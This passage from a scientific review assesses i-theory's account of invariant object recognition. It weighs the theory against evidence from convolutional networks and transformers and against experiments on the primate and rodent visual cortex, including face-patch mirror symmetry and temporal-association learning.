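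To test whether this matters for accuracy, they gave some networks a different random filter at every position, which destroys the invariance. Across 11 architectures, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on a grey-scale version of NORB and by 1.5 on a grey-scale version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks without shared filters were still far better than a classifier working on raw pixels, so sharing filters across positions explains only a small part of the success of random networks.

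The best evidence that invariance goes with accuracy in trained networks concerns smooth deformations. In experiments published in 2021, Petrini, Matthieu Wyart and others divided a network's sensitivity to a small smooth deformation by its sensitivity to random noise of the same size. This ratio was about 1 before training and fell far below 1 in networks that performed well. For 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2 times the square root of the ratio, so a fall in the ratio from 0.1 to 0.01 went with a fall in error from about 6% to 2%.

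This is a correlation across networks, and better training could produce both the stability and the accuracy. Sensitivity to deformations did not correlate strongly with accuracy without the comparison with noise. Petrini also found that fully connected networks can become less invariant to deformations as they train, so an architecture without local filters may fail to learn the invariance.

Depth also seems to matter most when objects vary a lot. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) tested eight convolutional networks, HMAX and a classifier on raw pixels, using images of 3D models of cars, ships, animals, motorcycles and airplanes rendered at seven levels of variation in size, position and rotation. Shallow models could beat deep ones when the variation was weak, but larger variation required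 more layers. This fits i-theory's picture of a hierarchy that removes transformations step by step. However, Kheradpisheh and colleagues noted that only the tolerance to position comes from the architecture, so the networks had to learn the rest.

### Networks without pooling layers

Around 2015, network designers began to drop the pooling layers between convolutions without losing accuracy. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether such networks are still stable to deformations. They trained versions of a standard network, VGG, that differed only in how they reduced the resolution between blocks of layers. On CIFAR-10 they compared five methods, including maximum pooling, average pooling and keeping one pixel in four. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs,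 they compared maximum pooling with a learned filter that moves two pixels at a time. They trained each version five times from different random starts.

They then warped pictures by moving points on a grid up to 10 pixels in each direction for ImageNet and up to 2 for CIFAR-10. For each layer, they measured how much the warp changed the output, as a fraction of the typical difference between the outputs for two unrelated pictures. A value of 1 means that warping a picture changes the output as much as replacing it with an unrelated one typically does.

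Before training, the networks with pooling were clearly more stable. Training made them less stable and the networks without pooling more stable, so that all versions ended up with nearly the same stability at every layer. Ruderman and colleagues concluded that pooling starts a network off with too much stability for these tasks, and that training has to undo some of it.

The networks got their stability mainly from smoother filters. The smooth template (1, 2, 1) is the sum of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so its response is the sum of the responses of the two-pixel template (1, 1) at two neighbouring positions. A smooth filter thus does a little average pooling. An untrained network became more stable when Ruderman and colleagues blurred its random filters. They also made up tasks in which each class consisted of warped copies of a single handwritten digit, and stronger warping led to smoother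 filters.

These results refute the idea that a trained network's invariance comes from its pooling layers, but not i-theory's more general claim that it comes from pooling of some kind. If networks with and without pooling layers end up equally stable, training sets the amount of invariance to suit the task, and i-theory doesn't explain how. The experiment measured only average sensitivity to one family of random warps, not worst-case sensitivity.

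The labels also matter. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, the five versions no longer converged on a similar pattern of stability, and each kept one that depended on its architecture. This counts against a 2015 suggestion by Anselmi and colleagues that what the last hidden layer learns depends mostly on the input pictures and only weakly on the labels. They based it on hyper basis function networks with one hidden layer.

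In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) looked for invariance in single units by searching for sets of images that all strongly activate a unit but differ from each other as much as possible. In one layer of a trained VGG-19 network, all 256 units were more invariant than units of the same network with random weights. Like complex cells, some were almost perfectly invariant to the phase of a texture, meaning the exact position of its light and dark parts. Others responded to one shape even when it was locally distorted.

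So training creates most of this invariance. But the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, were much less invariant to phase, and ResNet-50 is the more accurate network. A network can evidently recognise objects well without an early stage of complex-like units.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Shifts are the only transformation for which a convolutional network should satisfy i-theory's theorems without learning. But Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that shifting or rescaling an image slightly can drastically change a network's output.

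They traced the failure to layers that keep only some of their outputs. The sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, limits how coarsely one can sample a signal without losing information, and networks violate this limit. The earlier eight-pixel example had this problem when the layer kept only every second output. Training on shifted copies made the networks invariant only for pictures very similar to typical training pictures.

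Engineers have since repaired much of this. In 2019 Richard Zhang found that ResNet-50 gave different answers for two random shifts of the same ImageNet photograph about 11% of the time. Blurring the outputs slightly before discarding some of them reduced this to about 9% and raised accuracy by almost one percentage point. In 2021 Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić obtained exact invariance for wrap-around shifts by letting the image determine which outputs to keep. In the eight-pixel example, the full outputs are 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 before the shift and 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 after it. The layer keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered outputs, whichever have the larger sum of squares. It therefore keeps 2, 0, 0, 2 before the shift and 2, 2, 0, 0 after it, which is the same sequence shifted by one place.

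These repairs suggest that networks perform better when they meet i-theory's conditions more exactly. But the gain is about one point of accuracy, and networks that violated the conditions were already very successful.

Invariance to rotation is much weaker. Morère and colleagues used a trained network to search for pictures of the same object, and reported that results dropped sharply once they rotated the query picture by 10 degrees or more. Photographs on the internet are mostly upright, so training did little to encourage this invariance. Building it in helps when the task requires it. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling tested networks on handwritten digits at random angles. Their ordinary convolutional network had an error of 5.0%. A version that also compared the input with each filter turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees had an error of 3.2% if it pooled over the rotations after every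 layer. Keeping the four orientations separate until the end, as in the covariant hierarchy recommended in i-theory, reduced the error to 2.3%.

### Invariance that does not carry over to new classes

I-theory's most distinctive prediction is that invariance learned from some objects carries over to all others. In 2022 Allan Zhou, Chelsea Finn and colleagues tested this in trained networks. They used data in which some classes had many examples and others very few, and applied the same kinds of change, such as rotation or a different background, to every class. Then they measured how much the network's output changed when they transformed a test picture. The networks were much less invariant for the small classes, even when the researchers rebalanced the data during training. A true HW module for rotations would have been equally invariant to them for large and small classes.

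For rotation in the picture plane, this result directly conflicts with the claim that training finds HW modules. It agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding that invariance from training on shifted copies holds only for pictures similar to the training pictures. The networks seem to have learned mostly what rotated examples of each common class look like. Under i-theory, invariance to changes such as a turning head should transfer only within a class, so the result would be expected for those changes.

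Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to produce the kinds of variation found across the whole data set, and used it to make varied copies of the rare examples. This improved accuracy, mostly on the small classes. The method resembles the idea of learning transformations once and applying them to new objects, but the researchers had to add it to the first network's training.

### Different pictures with the same output

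Trained networks are also invariant to changes that should affect their output. In 2019 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with a network that loses no information, so they could run it backwards from output to picture. They combined the class scores of one picture with the rest of the final output for another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the class scores of the first.

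A classifier is supposed to give different cats the same answer, so its scores can't be selective in i-theory's strict sense. The problem here is that pictures from different classes get equal scores. In 2023, Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues studied the layers before the scores. Starting from noise, they adjusted a picture until a chosen layer responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. For late layers, people usually could not recognise these pictures, and other networks often couldn't either. Each network had therefore learned its own invariances, which don't match the transformations of real objects. Networks trained without labels had the same problem. Training networks to resist small malicious changes to their input made the pictures more recognisable but did not fix this.

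A network can classify images accurately without registering how the parts of a picture fit together. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that looks at patches of 33 by 33 pixels, estimates how strongly each patch indicates each class, and averages the estimates. The arrangement of the patches has no effect on the average, yet the right class was among the network's five best guesses, out of 1,000 classes, for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Good scores on this benchmark therefore don't require selectivity in i-theory's sense, and evidence from trained networks weighs against the claim that they have it.

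### What learned filters add

The good results with random filters came from small networks and small image sets. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) repeated the test with an eight-layer network on ImageNet, fixing the first layers at random values and training the others. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to guessing with three or more. Filters copied from a network trained on a very different half of the classes, such as animals instead of man-made objects, did better than random ones. According to the paper, different layer sizes or starting values might have improved the results with random filters.

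Later work narrowed the gap between random and trained networks on easier tasks. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports that a network with thousands of random filters per layer beat other random networks and was competitive with trained ones, although image backgrounds strongly influenced its results.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues made a cleaner measurement in 2019 by calculating exactly what an infinitely wide convolutional network would learn. The filters in such a network hardly move from their random starting values during training, so it behaves as a fixed kernel machine. On CIFAR-10, pooling over all positions raised its accuracy by roughly ten points, to 77%. An ordinary trained network of the same design scored about six points more, and the best networks of the time, with further refinements, scored above 95%.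 Fixed random templates with pooling can therefore reach fairly high accuracy, as i-theory predicts, but the best results depend on templates that training has changed.

In 2023 Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper reported that modern networks can reach high accuracy with fixed random spatial filters, as long as they learn how to combine them. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, so a weighted sum of nine random filters can almost always reproduce any other. The network still learns its templates indirectly, by learning the weights in these sums.

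### Transformers and built-in symmetry at scale

By the mid-2020s the dominant architecture in machine learning was the transformer, which has no pooling over shifted templates. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied it to images. Their vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds to each one a learned code for its position. The network then updates each patch with information from all the others, using weights that depend on dot products between patches. These dot products compare parts of the input with each other instead of with a stored orbit. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, so the layers are not covariant with shifts.

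When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they first trained it on 300 million pictures, it scored 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a convolutional network first trained on the same pictures. The best convolutional network of the time, which used a different training method, scored about 88.5%. This fits the theorems on sample complexity, because built-in symmetry helped most when data were scarce. But it also means that the symmetry can't be the reason the largest networks generalise.

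In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks with as much computation as the transformers had received, and both reached about 90% accuracy. At that scale, the convolutional networks' built-in symmetry made little difference.

Transformers may learn some of the missing symmetry. In 2022 Nate Gruver, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the outputs of hundreds of trained image networks followed small transformations of the input. Larger and more accurate networks were generally more covariant, whatever their architecture, and some trained transformers were more covariant than convolutional networks. Invariance is also still a training goal. In 2025 Meta trained DINOv3, a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, partly by making different crops of the same image produce matching outputs.

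Whether to build symmetry into a network or have it learn the symmetry from data is still an open question in physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are exact. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of protein structure, dropped the part of its predecessor that had built-in symmetry under rotation and trained on randomly rotated copies instead. In the same year, Johann Brehmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulation of colliding rigid bodies. The covariant transformer, which had the symmetry built in, needed less data, though the unconstrained one closed this gap when it trained long enough on rotated copies. But the covariant one was more accurate at every amount of computation they tried.

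In 2025 Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh studied networks that predict the forces between atoms. They found that the error of covariant networks fell faster as data, network size and computation grew, so their advantage increased with scale. This agrees with Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem that invariance to a continuous group can speed up the fall in error, though that theorem concerns kernel machines.

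The contrast between photographs and atoms probably comes from how exact the symmetry is. The laws of physics do not change when a molecule turns. A photograph has edges, a usual orientation and a subject near the middle, so strict invariance discards some useful information. With enough data, a network without the constraint can learn to use that information, as in the calculation by Mohammad and colleagues of when imposing an imperfect symmetry stops helping.

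### Rival explanations

I-theory starts from templates that already exist, so it leaves out how a network learns them. It also explains little about language. Transformers trained on text generalise at least as impressively as image networks, but the useful changes to a sentence, such as a paraphrase, do not form a group. Reordering words does form one, but "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" lie in the same orbit and mean different things. I-theory might be right about images and sounds, but it can't be the general reason why deep learning works if it covers only those.

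The main general alternative explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. Suppose a linear model is trained on one example, the input (2, 1) with the answer 5. The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit it. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at (2, 1), the shortest weight vector that fits. A similar tendency in deep networks could explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still generalise when the labels are meaningful. This explanation applies to text as well as images, and it doesn't require pooling or convolution.

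But this preference alone can't explain why convolutional networks learn images from far fewer examples than fully connected ones. A fully connected network with the usual random starting weights learns just as well if someone scrambles the pixels of every picture in the same way, so it can't be using the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. In 2020 Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora constructed a task on which any learner of this kind needs a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of pixels, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number.

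I-theory does better here because it gives a reason for the architecture. But the architecture uses both local filters and shared filters, and the group later attributed most of the architecture's advantage to locality. Weight sharing is what makes a layer an HW module for shifts, so this in effect gives up most of the original explanation.

Researchers have recently tried to supply the missing account of training. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that gradient-based training of residual networks, whose layers add corrections to their input, can efficiently learn a class of hierarchical models. In these models, some labels are simple functions of the picture, and others are simple functions of simpler labels, as "car" might depend on "wheel" and "windscreen". Training can find this hierarchy without anyone specifying it. The proof covers training one layer at a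 time on data with many labels, ranging from easy to hard. Real image collections have few such intermediate labels, so it is unclear how far the result explains the networks people use.

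## Tests against the visual cortex

I-theory began as an account of the ventral stream in roughly the first 100 milliseconds of vision, so it could be right about the brain even if trained networks work differently. Poggio's group has derived many properties of the visual cortex from it, but neuroscientists had discovered most of them before Poggio posted the first version of the theory in July 2011. Explaining a known fact is weaker evidence than predicting an unknown one, because theorists who already know the answer can choose assumptions that lead to it.

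| Property | Main evidence | Relation to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| V1 simple cells resemble Gabor functions | 1980s | Known before |
| Separate regions respond to faces and bodies | 1997–2001 | Known before |
| Altered experience breaks position invariance | 2005–2010 | Known before |
| Neurons in face patch AL respond alike to left and right profiles | 2010 | Known before |
| Tolerance to small changes appears before tolerance to large ones | 2014 | Partly known before |
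| Complex cells need experience that is continuous in time | 2020 | Predicted |
| Every visual and auditory area has simple and complex cells | Partial | Predicted, still open |
| Objects that change in similar ways share a region | Indirect | Predicted, still open |

### Gabor-like cells in V1

I-theory derives Gabor-shaped templates from the need to tolerate shifts and changes of scale at the same time. A brain would also have to acquire these templates. Anselmi and Poggio call it "biologically rather implausible" that V1 cells simply store the frames of a movie, so they assume that the cells learn the templates gradually.

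Their starting point is Hebb's rule, under which a synapse gets stronger when its input and the neuron are active together. On its own, this rule makes the weights grow without limit. In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that prevents this:

Δw = αy(x − yw)

Here x is the input, w is the list of synaptic weights (the template), y is their dot product and α is a small learning rate. With w = (1, 0, 0), x = (2, 1, 0) and α = 0.1, the response y is 2. Hebb's rule alone would add (0.4, 0.2, 0) to the weights. Oja's term subtracts (0.4, 0, 0), so the new weights are (1, 0.2, 0), which point closer to the input and are hardly larger overall.

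Oja showed that the weights settle on the first principal component of the inputs, the unit-length pattern whose squared dot product with the inputs is largest on average. With some noise, or inhibition between neighbouring neurons, other neurons can learn further components, each the best pattern perpendicular to the earlier ones.

In the group's simulations, model cells that learned from natural images by this kind of rule acquired Gabor-like templates. The ratio of a template's length along its stripes to its width across them was similar to that recorded in monkeys, cats and mice. But the cells learned only the wave in the Gabor function. The simulation supplied the envelope by passing each cell's input through a bell-shaped window, which represents the spread of synapses on its dendrites.

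The Gabor shape of V1 cells can't show that invariance is the goal, although Anselmi and Poggio write that invariance is the only computational justification they know for that shape. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar templates by requiring that a few active units describe each image, without requiring invariance.

### Simple and complex cells in other areas

Anselmi and Poggio predict that all visual and auditory areas contain simple and complex cells. They define complex cells more broadly than physiologists do, as any cells that pool the outputs of simple cells into a histogram or a moment. They also suggest that a single neuron could perform both functions, with branches of its dendrites acting as simple cells. This would explain why simple and complex cells look the same under a microscope, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because the simple cells might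 not exist as separate neurons.

A direct test requires data on both the responses of neurons and their wiring. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports such a test in mouse V1. The researchers built models that predict each neuron's responses, used them to create very different images that should all excite the same neuron, and tested these images in live animals. They then used MICrONS, a data set that combines recordings with a wiring map of a piece of mouse visual cortex. Neurons were more invariant than the neurons that sent them signals, as the pooling account predicts.

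The invariance took a less expected form, in which a fine texture could shift within one part of a neuron's receptive field (the part of the picture that affects its response), but a coarse pattern had to be at a fixed place in the other part. An HW module that pools one template over shifts would tolerate shifts of the whole pattern. Adding a pooled response to an unpooled one could produce the observed behavior, but i-theory gives no reason for adding them. The researchers suggest that this behavior helps to find object boundaries.

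The evidence from humans is less direct. *Study on Representation Invariances of CNNs and Human Visual Information Processing* (2020) compared how well networks trained with and without altered copies of images predicted activity in brain scans. Training on altered copies improved predictions for parts of every area in the ventral stream, and more so in higher areas. This suggests that invariance grows along the whole stream, but it is not evidence that simple and complex cells produce it.

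### The timing and range of invariance

If each layer pools over a wider window than the last, tolerance to small changes should appear earlier than tolerance to large ones. Isik, Meyers and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The dynamics of invariant object recognition in the human visual system* using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They could identify the object a person was looking at from signals as early as 60 milliseconds after it appeared. They could identify it despite a change in size from about 125 milliseconds, and despite a change in position from about 150. In both cases, tolerance to smaller changes came first, and the source of the activity moved forward from the back of the brain.

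These results fit i-theory, but they fit HMAX and any other hierarchy with growing receptive fields equally well. Neuroscientists had long known that receptive fields grow along the ventral stream.

The results also fit poorly with the 100-millisecond limit. That limit comes largely from monkeys, whose signals arrive sooner. In people, activity emerges in the early visual areas at around 80 milliseconds and in later areas between 110 and 170, according to *Reliability and Generalizability of Similarity-Based Fusion of MEG and fMRI Data* (2019). Leibo, Poggio and others wrote in their 2016 work on face patches that feedback, meaning signals travelling backwards through the cortex, probably plays a major role after about 80 milliseconds. Human invariance at 125 to 150 milliseconds could therefore depend partly on feedback, which i-theory leaves out.

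The theory also predicts how much invariance people have. The group's 2014 memo on cortical magnification proposed a pooling window that widens with template size, which gives broad tolerance to changes of scale but limited tolerance to shifts. In 2020 Yena Han, Gemma Roig, Gad Geiger and Poggio tested this by briefly showing Korean letters to people who did not know them. After one exposure, people recognised the letters over a wide range of sizes, but their tolerance to shifts was limited and depended on the letter's size and position. This is one of the better results for the theory, although earlier experiments had already found limited tolerance to shifts.

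According to *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* (2026), Edmund Rolls and colleagues found neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, at the top of the ventral stream, whose responses to faces and objects hardly depend on position, size or contrast, or in some cases on view. But this area doesn't discard information about transformations. In 2016 Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and others reported that simple classifiers could read an object's position, size and pose better from inferotemporal neurons than from neurons in V4, an earlier area.

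Anselmi and Poggio answer that the same simple cells can feed two kinds of complex cell, one that pools over poses for each identity and one that pools over identities for each pose. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis about the cortex hard to refute, because i-theory is then consistent both with neurons that keep pose information and with neurons that discard it.

### Learning from closeness in time

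Each complex cell has to connect to the simple cells that store versions of the same template. I-theory explains this wiring by the trace rule, which Peter Földiák proposed in 1991. Under this rule, a synapse gets stronger when its input is active and the receiving neuron has been active recently. If a cup moves from left to right, the simple cell for "cup on the left" excites the complex cell, and a trace of that activity remains when the simple cell for "cup on the right" fires a moment later. The second connection therefore gets stronger too.

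If the brain learns in this way, showing it two different objects in quick succession should teach it a false invariance. In 2005 David Cox, DiCarlo and colleagues had people look at computer-generated objects that changed identity during an eye movement, when such changes go unnoticed. After about an hour, people confused the two objects at the position where the swap had happened, but not elsewhere. In 2008 Nuo Li and DiCarlo did a similar experiment with monkeys, using very different objects such as a teacup and a sailboat. In less than an hour, single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex began to lose their preference for one object over the other at the swapped position. Li and DiCarlo didn't test whether the monkeys confused the objects.

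In *Learning and disrupting invariance in visual recognition with a temporal association rule*, Isik, Leibo and Poggio (2012) used a version of HMAX to investigate why everyday interruptions such as sudden occlusions don't ruin invariance if it is so easy to break. They replaced the model's hand-built final pooling stage with one learned by a simplified trace rule, which connects each new complex cell to all the simple cells that are highly active during one stretch of time. On a test with 20 faces and 20 cars, the learned version tolerated shifts in position as well as the original.

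They then swapped a face and a car at one position during training. As in the monkeys, a single complex cell responded less to its preferred object at that position and more to the other, while its responses elsewhere stayed the same. To study a whole population, they swapped faces and cars at random throughout the training sequences, which wires some simple cells to the wrong complex cells:

- When they swapped 12.5% of the images, the effect on recognition was negligible.
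- At 25%, performance was not significantly different from normal, especially with many complex cells.
- At 50%, performance was "still reasonable" if there were enough complex cells.

*Exploiting temporal continuity of views to learn visual object invariance* (Bart and Hegdé, 2013) explains that the errors are infrequent and fall at random positions, so most cells still respond correctly at any one position. This can't explain the result at 50%, where correct cells are no longer a majority. Isik and colleagues attribute the remaining performance to redundant cells that learn from similar objects. The simulation shows that large effects on single neurons need not affect recognition, but nobody has tested this in the monkeys.

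The monkey experiment is a problem for i-theory's account of the cortex. Anselmi and Poggio expect the inferotemporal cortex to receive inputs that are already invariant to position. If so, any effect that a swap at one position has on neurons there should be the same at all positions. Either the learning took place in earlier areas or the inputs still carry some information about position.

The strongest support for learning from closeness in time comes from an experiment on rats that Giulio Matteucci and Davide Zoccolan reported in 2020. Anselmi and colleagues had suggested this kind of experiment in 2014, proposing to test their predictions on animals, such as mice, raised in virtual environments. Some young rats saw ordinary videos, while others saw videos with the frames in scrambled order. The second group developed far fewer complex cells in V1, and these worked less well, but their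 simple cells were normal. I-theory predicts this result if simple cells learn patterns and complex cells learn which patterns follow each other. However, any model with a trace rule leads to the same prediction.

### Regions for faces, bodies and words

Brain scans had revealed regions for faces, bodies and written words by 2001. I-theory explains these regions by the need for class-specific templates. However, such templates only require separate modules, which could be scattered over the cortex if they were wired correctly. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2015 paper on domain-specific regions that explaining the regions also requires assuming that modules for similar objects lie close together. They suggest that this shortens the wiring.

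Under this assumption, their method of grouping objects by how similarly they change models how regions might form. Clusters of faces and of bodies formed in all three mixtures of objects they tried, even when only 16 of the 156 objects were faces. Most other objects ended up in very small groups, so they suggest that the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects in general, consists of many specialised regions too small for a scanner to detect. The simulation covered only five categories of object and one transformation, rotation in depth.

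Evolution can't have prepared a brain region for words, but i-theory would still predict that they have their own modules, because they change in ways that other objects don't, such as from one typeface to another. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* (2015) describes two studies that show the role of experience. In one, a small region responded more strongly to Hebrew words in people who read Hebrew than in people who don't. In the other, Krishna Srihasam and colleagues trained monkeys on letters and numerals, and new regions for these symbols formed in monkeys that started young but not in those that started as adults. The monkeys trained in their home cages, so they saw the symbols from many distances and angles. The new regions responded to the symbols regardless of size, position and font.

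But theories based on expertise also predict a new region after years of practice. In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects separated the two tasks by themselves, without any rule that grouped objects by how they change. To test between these explanations, Leibo and colleagues proposed training monkeys to recognise new objects from several unfamiliar classes after seeing each object from one viewpoint. Their theory predicts clearer clusters for classes whose members change in more similar ways. In 2022 Anselmi and Poggio still called this link a conjecture.

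Behavioural experiments have the same limitation. In 1992 Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman found that people who had learned a bent-wire object from one view could recognise it only within about 30 degrees of that view. I-theory explains this well, since invariance doesn't transfer between wire shapes. In 1998 Michael Tarr and Isabel Gauthier found that what people learned about some viewpoints of an object did transfer to similar objects. However, objects that look alike usually also change alike, so it is hard to determine whether the transfer depends on how the objects look or how they change.

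### Left and right profiles

Monkeys have several small face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, where most neurons respond mainly to faces. In 2010 Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao recorded from a sequence of them. Neurons in the middle patches, ML and MF, each prefer one head orientation. Neurons in the most forward patch, AM, respond to a person's identity almost regardless of orientation. In AL, which lies between these patches, a neuron that prefers the left profile typically responds about as strongly to the right profile, but not to the front of the face. This stage is puzzling because a model can pool stored views directly, as i-theory's earlier models did.

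*View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2016) derives mirror-symmetric tuning from Oja's rule. When a symmetric face turns from one profile to the other, the set of views contains the mirror image of each view. The mirrored first principal component of this set has the same dot products with the mirrored views as the original component has with the original views, so its average squared response is the same. The first principal component maximizes this average. If only one pattern and its negative reach the maximum, the mirrored component must be the original or its negative. The same argument works for later components, so each one is symmetric or antisymmetric.

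A "face" of three pixels illustrates this. Let the left profile be (2, 1, 0), the front view (1, 2, 1) and the right profile (0, 1, 2). The first two components and their responses are:

| Component | Left profile | Front | Right profile | Squared responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) | 1.71 | 2.41 | 1.71 | 2.9, 5.8, 2.9 |
| Antisymmetric (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 2, 0, 2 |

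After squaring, the antisymmetric component responds equally to both profiles and not at all to the front, like many neurons in AL. The squaring is needed because a neuron that responded only to positive matches would respond to the left profile but not the right.

In the model, each neuron in AM adds up the squared responses for all the components of one template face. By Pythagoras's theorem, this sum is the squared length of the part of the image that can be built from weighted sums of the template's views. In the three-pixel example, the three views can build any image, so the sum is the same for every image of unit length and cannot be used to tell images apart. Real pictures have far more pixels than a template has views, so the sum can differ between them. In the simulations, which used 39 views of each of 20 template faces, the model was as good at matching new faces as one that stored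 the views directly, provided it used enough components.

The group stressed that the result depends on the learning rule. Independent component analysis, a related rule, also gave approximate invariance but no mirror symmetry. They took this as a hint that learning in AL resembles Oja's rule, and wrote that existing models, including deep networks, do not produce mirror symmetry.

That last claim turned out to be wrong. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, tested AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on nine views of each of 225 objects. Their index of mirror symmetry is near 0 when there is none and 1 when it is perfect. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards. An untrained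 AlexNet showed no such jump. Several other convolutional networks also showed mirror symmetry, but a vision transformer did not.

The proposed explanation for the invariance to reflection is that training makes the last convolutional layer roughly covariant with reflection, and pooling then combines the values across positions. For example, if a picture gives the map (3, 0, 1), its mirror image gives (1, 0, 3), and pooling gives the same result for both.

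To find out what in the training matters, they trained four copies of a smaller network:

- **Ten kinds of animals and vehicles:** the network developed mirror symmetry for faces, although its training set had no face category.
- **Photographs of house numbers:** there was very little mirror symmetry, since most digits are asymmetric.
- **House numbers, half of them mirrored, with the same labels:** the symmetry appeared.
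- **The same pictures, with mirrored digits labelled as ten new classes:** the symmetry largely disappeared.

The last two networks saw identical pictures, so the cause must be the need to treat mirror images alike. Mirror symmetry in AL is therefore not good evidence for Oja's rule. The networks' symmetry also holds across the visual field, as it does in AL neurons, which largely tolerate changes of position, whereas the model based on Oja's rule is symmetric only for faces centred in the picture. This limitation applies to the simulation more than to i-theory as a whole, in which earlier layers would first remove the effect of position.

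The new explanation shares the core of i-theory, which is covariance followed by pooling. But its network needs labels to learn the templates, while Oja's rule needs only views of a turning face. Monkeys don't receive thousands of labels, although Farzmahdi and colleagues argue that monkeys, like the network, need to recognise symmetric objects from both sides.

Farzmahdi and colleagues predict mirror-symmetric neurons for symmetric objects other than faces, in regions at the same level as AL. The proof for Oja's rule uses only the symmetry of the training views, so it predicts the same for any symmetric class that has its own module. Finding such neurons would support both explanations but wouldn't distinguish between them.

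### What Anselmi and Poggio still count as untested

In 2022 Anselmi and Poggio still listed several claims about the ventral stream as predictions. Besides simple and complex cells in every area, they include:

1. **Access to memory from lower areas.** Signatures from V2, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex should reach memory, either directly or through neurons in higher areas that carry the same signals. Otherwise the brain could not recognise a part, such as an eye, separately from the whole face.
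2. **Division of labour.** V1, V2, V4 and possibly the posterior inferotemporal cortex should deal mainly with shifts and changes of scale. The rest of the inferotemporal cortex should consist of many parallel modules, for large and small classes of objects.
3. **Learning at any age.** Animals should be able to learn exact or approximate invariance to any geometric change of an image, as infants or as adults. The theory also allows for evolution to have built in the basic invariances, so finding them at birth would not refute it.

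In 2012, Isik, Leibo and Poggio added a more specific prediction, that invariance to class-specific changes, such as a turning head, would be easier to disrupt than invariance to shifts. As evidence, they noted that people confused faces after only a few exposures to a face that slowly changed identity as it turned, whereas the experiment with shifts took about an hour. The two experiments used different objects, so a proper test would have to use the same objects for both.

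Anselmi and Poggio also leave open which learning rule the cortex uses and whether recognition uses 3D information. If the brain could store objects in 3D, for example by combining the views of both eyes, rotation in depth would be a group. Stored 3D views of a few arbitrary objects would then be enough to recognise any new object from any side, as long as no part of it hid another. People's difficulty with bent wires suggests the brain doesn't work this way, but Anselmi and Poggio say this needs further checking.
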